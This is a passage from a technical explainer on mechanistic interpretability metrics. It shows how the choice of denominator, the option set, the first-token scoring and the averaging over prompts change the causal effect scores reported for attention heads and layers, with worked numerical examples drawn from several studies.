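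| Model | Accuracy, letter alone | Accuracy, space with letter | Calibration error, letter alone | Calibration error, space with letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10 | 0.72 |

Accuracy rose in all 15 models when the space and the letter formed one token, though mostly by less than 3 points. Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in first place. The largest gain was over 11%, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, the difference in accuracy was not significant.

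The changes in calibration matter more for a relative drop than the changes in accuracy. A relative drop depends on the clean confidence, and the calibration changes show that this confidence can move noticeably even when most answers stay the same. *Mind the Gap* involves no interventions, so it leaves open how far a head's score would move. Two studies of the same model could still disagree about a head because only one of them ends its prompt with a space.

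### When the first token isn't the answer

All of these measures assume that the model's next token is its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this fails. The model may open with a token outside the option set, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a token that only looks like an option, such as the "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

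They tested eight instruction-tuned models on 14 benchmarks, scoring only the probabilities of the valid options as the first token of the reply. They then repeated the test with a fixed opening to the reply, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", so that the answer letter would come next. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU and from 31.8% to 98.3% on SciQ, a set of science questions. The average gain over all the benchmarks was 25.9 points for Gemma-2-9B, 6.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.8 for Ministral-8B. The opening occasionally lowered a score, as when Gemma-7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral decisions.

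The low scores for Gemma-2-9B came from restricted comparisons. Restriction can't recover an answer that the first token doesn't contain, and it can make a nearly meaningless preference look strong. Suppose A has a probability of 0.003, B 0.001, and C and D 0.0005 each. A's restricted probability is 0.60, though the model starts only one in 200 replies with any of these letters. If an intervention lowers A to 0.001, the restricted probability drops by 44%, but this is almost no evidence about the model's written answers.

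*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the written answers of instruction-tuned models and found a large mismatch between the two. The scores were also more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers were, and more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains why relying on scores made sense for earlier models. Models such as BERT, when fine-tuned for a task, could only give probabilities to the available options, and early GPT-style models followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret.

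*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* defends first-token scoring for current models on the grounds that the relative probabilities of the letters are meaningful as long as the model follows instructions reasonably well, even if it would have begun its answer with filler. This is plausible for many models, and Ministral's small gain fits it. But Gemma-2-9B is also instruction-tuned, and just adding an instruction to its prompt raised its MMLU score to 70.2%. The assumption therefore needs checking for each combination of model and prompt, ideally by comparing the most probable letter with the written answer in both the clean and the intervened run.

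Fixing the opening of the reply is a simple remedy, and Lieberum and colleagues' open bracket works similarly. But when the opening practically forces a letter, the total probability of the option letters is close to 1, and softmax hides much of the effect of any head that raises the logits of letters in general. A free opening is better for studying those heads.

### Answers longer than one token

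Many answers are words or phrases that take up several tokens. *JET* (2026) scores the text of each candidate answer instead of its label. The program feeds the answer's tokens into the model one after another and records the probability of each, given the question and the tokens before it, with the full vocabulary in the denominator. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole string, so the drops combine as

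1 − string drop = (1 − drop for token 1) · (1 − drop for token 2) · …

A score based on the first token ignores the probabilities of the answer's later tokens. Suppose the right answer is "New York" and the model gives "New" a probability of 0.80 and "York" a probability of 0.90 after "New". If overwriting a head leaves "New" at 0.80 but lowers the probability of "York" to 0.45 and raises that of "Jersey", the first-token score shows no drop, even though the probability of the full string falls by 50%, from 0.72 to 0.36.

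A head can score higher on long answers without having a larger effect on any token, because the drops on individual tokens compound. If each of five tokens loses 10% of its probability, the probability of the whole string drops by 41%. Taking the fifth root of the remaining 59% gives the average share kept per token, 90%.

A head's output at one position can directly affect only the prediction of the next token. To measure the head's direct effect on the whole answer string, the researcher must therefore overwrite it at the last prompt token and at every answer token except the last.

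In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) use different scores at different stages of one experiment. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B prompts with ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the examples' answers. They then tested whether adding a vector to the residual stream would make the model do the task anyway. To find heads for building this vector, they patched heads one at a time and measured the probability of the right answer's first token. To evaluate the vector, they used the log-probability of the complete right answer minus that of a complete wrong answer from the same task, including the end-of-sequence token in both.

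The end-of-sequence token makes answers such as "walk" and "walked" mutually exclusive. Without it, a string's probability is the probability that the output begins with that string. If "walked" consists of the tokens "walk" and "ed", then "walk" would always be at least as probable as "walked", because every output that begins with "walked" also begins with "walk".

On 64 new prompts per model, patching in activations from the correctly matched examples at all remaining layers raised the score, measured in natural logarithms, by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The added vector achieved 54% and 82% of these gains, respectively. The evaluation therefore doesn't depend on the first token, but the choice of heads does, so a head that matters only for the later part of a word could have gone unnoticed. The score also compares only two options, so a positive value means that the right answer beats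 the one alternative, but the model might still write something else.

Shih and colleagues used a separate task in which each state is a region letter followed by a phase letter. To find heads that affect the phase, they supplied the correct region letter and then measured the probability of the phase letter. This isolates the phase letter's factor in the string's probability, and the same method would work equally well for "York" after "New".

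Scoring the text of an option instead of its letter can also change how much a model appears to know. In Lieberum and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla got 26% right when they scored letters, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 32% when they scored the answer text. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% with letters and 65% with text. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the smaller model has some of the knowledge but can't match an answer to its letter. A search for the components behind the smaller model's choice of letter would therefore find little.

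### When restriction is the right choice

Restriction is the right choice when the question is which option is most probable. Many evaluation programs take the most probable of the four letters as the answer, so the option mass doesn't affect their result. Restriction also helps when comparing two prompts if the model is more likely to answer with a letter on one of them. The full probability of an option would mix that difference with how the model divides probability among the options.

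The set then has to include every option that could win, which is why two letters weren't enough when C was promoted. The researcher should choose the set before looking at the results and use the same one in both runs. If the program picks the two most probable letters separately in each run, the drop compares probabilities with different denominators, and the decomposition no longer applies.

Reporting the option mass next to the restricted probability takes no extra runs, because both come from the same softmax. A clean mass of 0.95 suggests that the letters cover most of what the model is likely to write next, but a mass of 0.005 means that the prompt needs fixing before it is used to rank heads. *My Answer is C* reports that first-token scores are especially unreliable for questions that a model might refuse to answer. If the option set contains only the four letters, a head that makes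 the model refuse can have a restricted drop of zero.

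## Choosing the denominator and averaging over prompts

The normalised probability drop divides the change in the answer's probability by the answer's clean probability. Other studies divide a similar change by a different denominator, and most of them then average over many prompts. Either step can change a score's size and occasionally its sign.

### One intervention, five scores

Suppose a researcher takes a head's output from the swapped planet question, where D is correct, and puts it into the run on the original question. The probability of "B" falls from 0.80 to 0.60, "D" rises from 0.067 to 0.20, and the other two letters rise to 0.10 each.

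Vig and colleagues would compare the two candidates with each other. Their score takes the ratio of the two probabilities in the intervened run, divides it by the same ratio in the clean run, and subtracts 1. Yan and colleagues use a score of the same form.

The ratio of "D" to "B" rises from 1/12 to 1/3, so the effect is 3. In the nurse example, the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to 13.1, so the effect is 92.6. With "she" in the numerator, the same change would have scored −0.99. The score is very sensitive to the smallest probability, which here is about 0.02 for "she" after the change. Recomputing the effect from the published probabilities, which are rounded to two decimals, gives 116.

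Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, average two relative changes. They run a model on one sum, whose result is r′, and patch in a layer's output from another sum, whose result is r. The score is

½ · [(P_int(r) − P_clean(r)) / P_clean(r) + (P_clean(r′) − P_int(r′)) / P_int(r′)]

The first term measures the rise in the probability of the other sum's result and divides it by the original probability. The second measures the fall in the probability of the run's own result and divides it by the intervened probability. If the patch works as expected, each term divides by the smaller of its two probabilities, which makes the score large. For the planet question, with D as r and B as r′, the terms are 2 and 0.33, and their mean is 1.17. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo,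 Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses the same average, but it changes the text of a question instead of the activations and restricts the probabilities to the integers from 1 to 300.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, use only the second kind of term:

patch effect = (P_clean − P_int) / P_int

If an answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the normalised drop (DE) is 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.94, while the patch effect is 0.85/0.05 = 17. In general, the patch effect is DE / (1 − DE), so a normalised drop of 0.99 becomes 99. Because the patch effect grows so quickly as DE approaches 1, its logarithm is plotted instead. The logarithm is undefined when a patch leaves the probability unchanged or raises it. Adding 1 before taking the logarithm avoids this, since log(1 + patch effect) is the drop in log-probability.

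What the effect means also depends on which answer is tracked. Mehrafarin and colleagues patched hidden states from a step-by-step solution into a run where the model had to answer a school mathematics problem directly, and tracked the answer the model gave without the patch. Llama 3.1 8B got only 8.7% of these direct answers right, so a high patch effect usually means that the model abandoned a wrong answer, not necessarily that it found the right one. The effect was high for every type of source token, but the share of patches that led to the right answer ranged from 13.2% for numbers used as operands to 41.8% for verbs.

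The remaining option is to divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which is 0.75 for "B", as before.

| Score | Denominator | Planet question | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised probability drop | P_clean | 0.25 | Below 1; lower limit depends on P_clean |
| Gap-scaled drop | P_clean minus corrupted probability | 0.27 | No fixed limits |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | P_int | 0.33 | Above −1, no upper limit |
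| Stolfo and colleagues | P_clean for one answer, P_int for the other | 1.17 | Above −1, no upper limit |
| Vig and colleagues | Clean ratio of two answers | 3.00 | Above −1, no upper limit |

When the drop is divided by the clean value, even the upper limit of 1 holds only if the measure can't go below zero. Shih and colleagues measured the probability that a model continued from an edited internal state minus the probability that it continued from the original one. Blocking one attention connection lowered this difference from 0.525 to −0.050. They divided the drop by the clean value, which gave a relative reduction of 1.10.

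### A check against log-probabilities

Scores without an upper limit leave open whether a few huge values shaped the result. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using the sum

[log P_int(r) − log P_clean(r)] + [log P_clean(r′) − log P_int(r′)]

The softmax denominators cancel, so this is the change in the logit difference between the two results. In the planet example, it is log 3 + log(4/3) = log 4, or 1.39. The same places stood out as before: the first MLP layer at the operands, and attention and MLP layers at the last token. This is decent evidence that where the main sites are doesn't depend on the ratio. It is weaker evidence about finer rankings, such as the top 400 of 4,096 neurons in one layer, which were also chosen with the ratio formula.

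The ratio formula causes more trouble in one of their controls. To separate layers that carry the result from layers that carry the operands, they used pairs of sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Now r and r′ are the same token. If k is P_int / P_clean, the printed formula becomes

½ · (k + 1/k) − 1

When the two results coincide, the score is never negative, and for small changes it grows with the square of the change in log-probability. When the results differ, it grows roughly in proportion to that change. Weak effects therefore shrink much more than strong ones when the results coincide.

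That could distort their summary, which gives a group of layers its share of the summed log(1 + score). Suppose one layer changes the relevant log-probabilities by 2 and another by 0.5. The weaker layer's share is 20% when the results differ and 8% when they coincide, even though both layers do the same thing in each case. In GPT-J, the share of the later MLP layers at the last token fell from 40.2% to 4.4% when the results were held fixed. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, some of that fall comes from the formula itself, and it's hard to tell how much. Their log-probability version avoids this by using the absolute size of the change. The comparison with other tasks doesn't have this problem, because the two answers differed there too. The same layers had a share of 8.7% when the model only had to retrieve a number from the prompt and 4.2% when it recalled facts.

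### When the gap is close to zero

The particle physics paper *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) reports a score of 4.25 on a scale where 1 is meant to indicate full recovery. Rai and Ganguly trained a small transformer to tell whether a jet, a narrow spray of particles, came from a top quark or from lighter quarks and gluons. They measured the log-probability of "top" minus that of the alternative. They corrupted the input by replacing a jet's particles with those of another jet, then restored the clean output of one attention head at a time. The score is the resulting change in the log-probability difference, divided by the difference on the clean input minus the difference on the corrupted input.

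The mean difference was 0.021 in the clean runs and 0.089 in the corrupted ones, so the denominator was −0.068. If the score is a ratio of means, as these figures imply, the head that scored 4.25 changed the difference by 4.25 × (−0.068) = −0.29, from 0.089 to −0.20. Its large positive score therefore reflects a drop in the model's confidence that the jets came from top quarks. Another head, which scored −2.95, raised that confidence by 0.20. Both changes are small compared with the gap of about 6.2 between the average top jet and the average other jet after the first of the model's final classification layers.

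The denominator is probably so small because the averages mix both kinds of jet. Top jets alone average about 3.7 at that layer, so a clean mean of 0.021 is hard to explain otherwise. Exchanging particles within a mixed sample greatly raises the values for some jets and greatly lowers them for others, but leaves the mean roughly unchanged.

Random noise made the denominator positive instead, and Rai and Ganguly concluded that they couldn't combine those scores with the others. The unscaled changes would at least have had a consistent sign. Rai and Ganguly also tried exchanging whole jets, which kept the signs of all six scores they compared but lowered the score of 4.25 to 3.78. They attribute the lower scores to a smaller denominator, but a smaller denominator makes a score larger, so the numerators must have shrunk by a larger factor.

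Other tests, which don't need a gap, indicate that the head matters. Zeroing it lowered the log-probability difference on top jets by 1.49, the most of any head. A model with only this head active had an AUC of 0.868, against 0.979 for the full model (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks one class above the other, and 0.5 is chance). However, 4.25 is not a useful estimate of how much the head matters.

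Faithfulness scores for whole circuits often also use a gap from a baseline as the denominator. Changing the replacement activation then changes both the circuit's run and that baseline.

### The mean of the ratios and the ratio of the means

Suppose overwriting a head lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.45 on two prompts and raises it from 0.01 to 0.05 on a third. The relative drops are 50%, 50% and −400%. Their mean is −100%, which would suggest that the head suppresses the answer. But the average probability falls from 0.603 to 0.317, a drop of 47.5%.

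The two averages differ only in how they weight the prompts:

Σ(P_clean − P_int) / ΣP_clean = Σ w_i · DE_i, where w_i is prompt i's share of ΣP_clean

The mean of the ratios gives each prompt a third of the weight. In the ratio of the means, the third prompt has a weight of 0.55%. Other summaries of the same three prompts give yet other answers:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the relative drops | −100% |
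| Relative drop of the mean probabilities | 47.5% |
| Median relative drop | 50% |
| Mean log-probability drop, converted to a relative drop | −7.7% |
| Mean log-odds drop | 1.05 |

Averaging over prompts also introduces a systematic bias. Suppose a head raises the log-odds of an improbable answer by 2 on half the prompts and lowers them by 2 on the other half, so it has no consistent role. The relative drops are close to 86% and −639%, with a mean of −276%. Dividing by P_int instead gives 639% and −86%, with a mean of +276%. At low probabilities, variation between prompts is therefore enough to make a head look like a suppressor under one denominator and a supporter under the other.

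In the smallest GPT-2 model that Vig and colleagues tested, the probability of "he" after "The [profession] said that" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8%. They made the effect proportional to control for differences in the clean ratio, but the average effect on their 2,873 prompts about professions was between 97 and 225, depending on the model. A few prompts with a very small clean ratio could account for most of such an average. When they correlated effects with human ratings of stereotypes, they used the logarithm of the effect.

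### What the remedies cost

Many researchers keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. In the example, this would probably remove the third prompt and leave a mean drop of 50%. The result describes the head's role in successful answers, which is often what researchers want to measure. But a correct answer may not have a high probability, as in GPT-2's copying task, and keeping only high-probability answers makes the measure subject to the ceiling effects of softmax.

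Filtering also changes the mix of questions. Stolfo and colleagues used equal numbers of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, and GPT-J's accuracy ranged from 40.8% on division to 82.8% on multiplication. If they had kept only correct answers, division would have made up about 15% of the prompts and multiplication 31%. The filter alone would have lowered the average score of a layer that helps mainly with division. Filtering on the gap itself, the usual protection for recovery scores, needs even more care because it selects the prompts on which the corruption had a large effect. In their experiments on attention heads, Vig and colleagues used two datasets both in full and filtered by total effect. Comparing the two versions can show whether the filter matters.

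Averaging log-probabilities treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite, which removes the bias just described. It still gives full weight to changes nobody would notice. An answer that falls from one in a million to one in a billion adds 6.9 to the sum, ten times as much as an answer that falls from 0.90 to 0.45. Converting the average back into a relative drop also gives a different quantity. Since 1 − exp(−L) curves downwards,

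mean relative drop ≤ 1 − exp(−mean L)

with equality only if L is the same on every prompt. The −100% and −7.7% in the table are an example.

Dividing the mean drop by the mean original probability keeps improbable answers from dominating. When a program samples its answers, this ratio is the net loss of the answer over all the prompts, as a share of how often it originally came up. However, prompts with high original probabilities get the most weight. If one answer falls from 0.999 to 0.99 and another from 0.02 to 0.002, the ratio of the means is only 2.6%, even though the probability for the second head-prompt pair drops by 90%. Medians also keep single extreme values from dominating, but a head that matters on 40% of the prompts and does nothing on the rest has a median of zero.

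The choice makes little difference if the denominators barely vary. Shih and colleagues blocked a set of four attention connections on ten samples of their state-tracking task. The clean value of their measure was always between 0.725 and 0.825. Averaging the ten relative reductions gives 68.7%, and so does dividing the average reduction by the average clean value.

### Uncertainty in the denominator

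In their steering experiment, Shih and colleagues divided the average gain from an intervention by the average gain from a reference patch, and reported paired bootstrap intervals from 2,000 resamples. Each resample draws the same number of prompts, with replacement, and the score is recalculated. "Paired" means that each prompt's numerator and denominator stay together. If the program recalculates both averages each time, the interval includes the uncertainty in the denominator, which would be left out if the denominator were fixed.

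The reference gains were large in both models, so the ratios were stable even with 64 prompts. Replacing the activation at a single layer had an effect of 0.014 in Qwen, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.023, and −0.015 in Llama, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.005. These intervals support the claim that the patch did almost nothing.

The jet study's denominator of −0.068 is a much harder case, and the study gives no intervals for the six heads' scores. Suppose the gap between clean and corrupted input varied between jets with a standard deviation of 3, which is plausible when the two classes are 6.2 apart. With 2,000 independently drawn jets, the standard error of the mean gap would be 0.067, about as large as the mean gap itself. If the mean gap came out at −0.03 in one resample and 0.03 in another, a change of −0.29 would score 9.7 in the first and −9.7 in the second. Adding a confidence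 interval wouldn't make such an unstable ratio useful. It's better to report the change itself, with its own interval, and to choose a corruption or a group of inputs that produces a gap clearly different from zero.

Resampling prompts one by one can also make the uncertainty look too small. The 2,873 prompts about professions combine 17 templates with 169 professions, and prompts that share a template aren't independent. Testing whether a result would hold for new wordings requires resampling whole templates.

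### Comparing models and stages of training

Because of softmax, a head that adds 2 to the log-odds has a normalised drop of 76% when the clean log-odds are 0 but only 4.1% when they are 5. Dividing by the intervened probability instead of the clean one doesn't help, because that score falls from 319% to 4.3%. Fine-tuning can cause both falls by changing other parts of the model, so a researcher who compared the models before and after by either score would conclude that the head had become almost irrelevant, even though it still adds 2 to the log-odds.

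Gap-scaled logit differences avoid softmax but have a related problem. If a head restores 1 out of a gap of 2, it scores 50%. If training then increases the gap to 5 through other heads, the same contribution scores 20%. The head's share has fallen, but its output may not have changed. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately lets a reader see whether the head's contribution, the gap or both changed.

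The fine-tuning experiment by Stolfo and colleagues shows how hard such comparisons are. They trained Pythia 2.8B on sums with three operands, which raised its accuracy from 0.9% to 39.7%. The later MLP layers' share of the effect at the last token rose from 13.5% to 24.7%, and they describe this site as emerging with fine-tuning. But before fine-tuning, the model almost never gave either of the two results they tracked, so the score measured a shift between two unlikely answers. Training might have created the computation in these layers or strengthened one that was already there. The share also rose for pairs with the same result, from 6.7% to 13.6%, so the increase isn't specific to layers that carry the result. They also note that in GPT-J, the size of the effect for each operator was linked to how well the model could perform that operation.

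Proportional scores can also exaggerate differences between models. On the profession prompts, the average total effect was 225 for GPT-2 XL and 112 for GPT-2 small, which makes GPT-2 XL look twice as biased. If every prompt had the average effect, the logarithm of the ratio would change by 5.4 for GPT-2 XL and 4.7 for GPT-2 small.

The safest way to compare two models is to use the same prompts for both and report P_clean and P_int for each prompt, along with the differences in log-odds. Restricting the set to prompts that both models answer correctly makes the denominators more similar, but it selects for easier questions. With Pythia, this restriction would have left fewer than 1% of the prompts.
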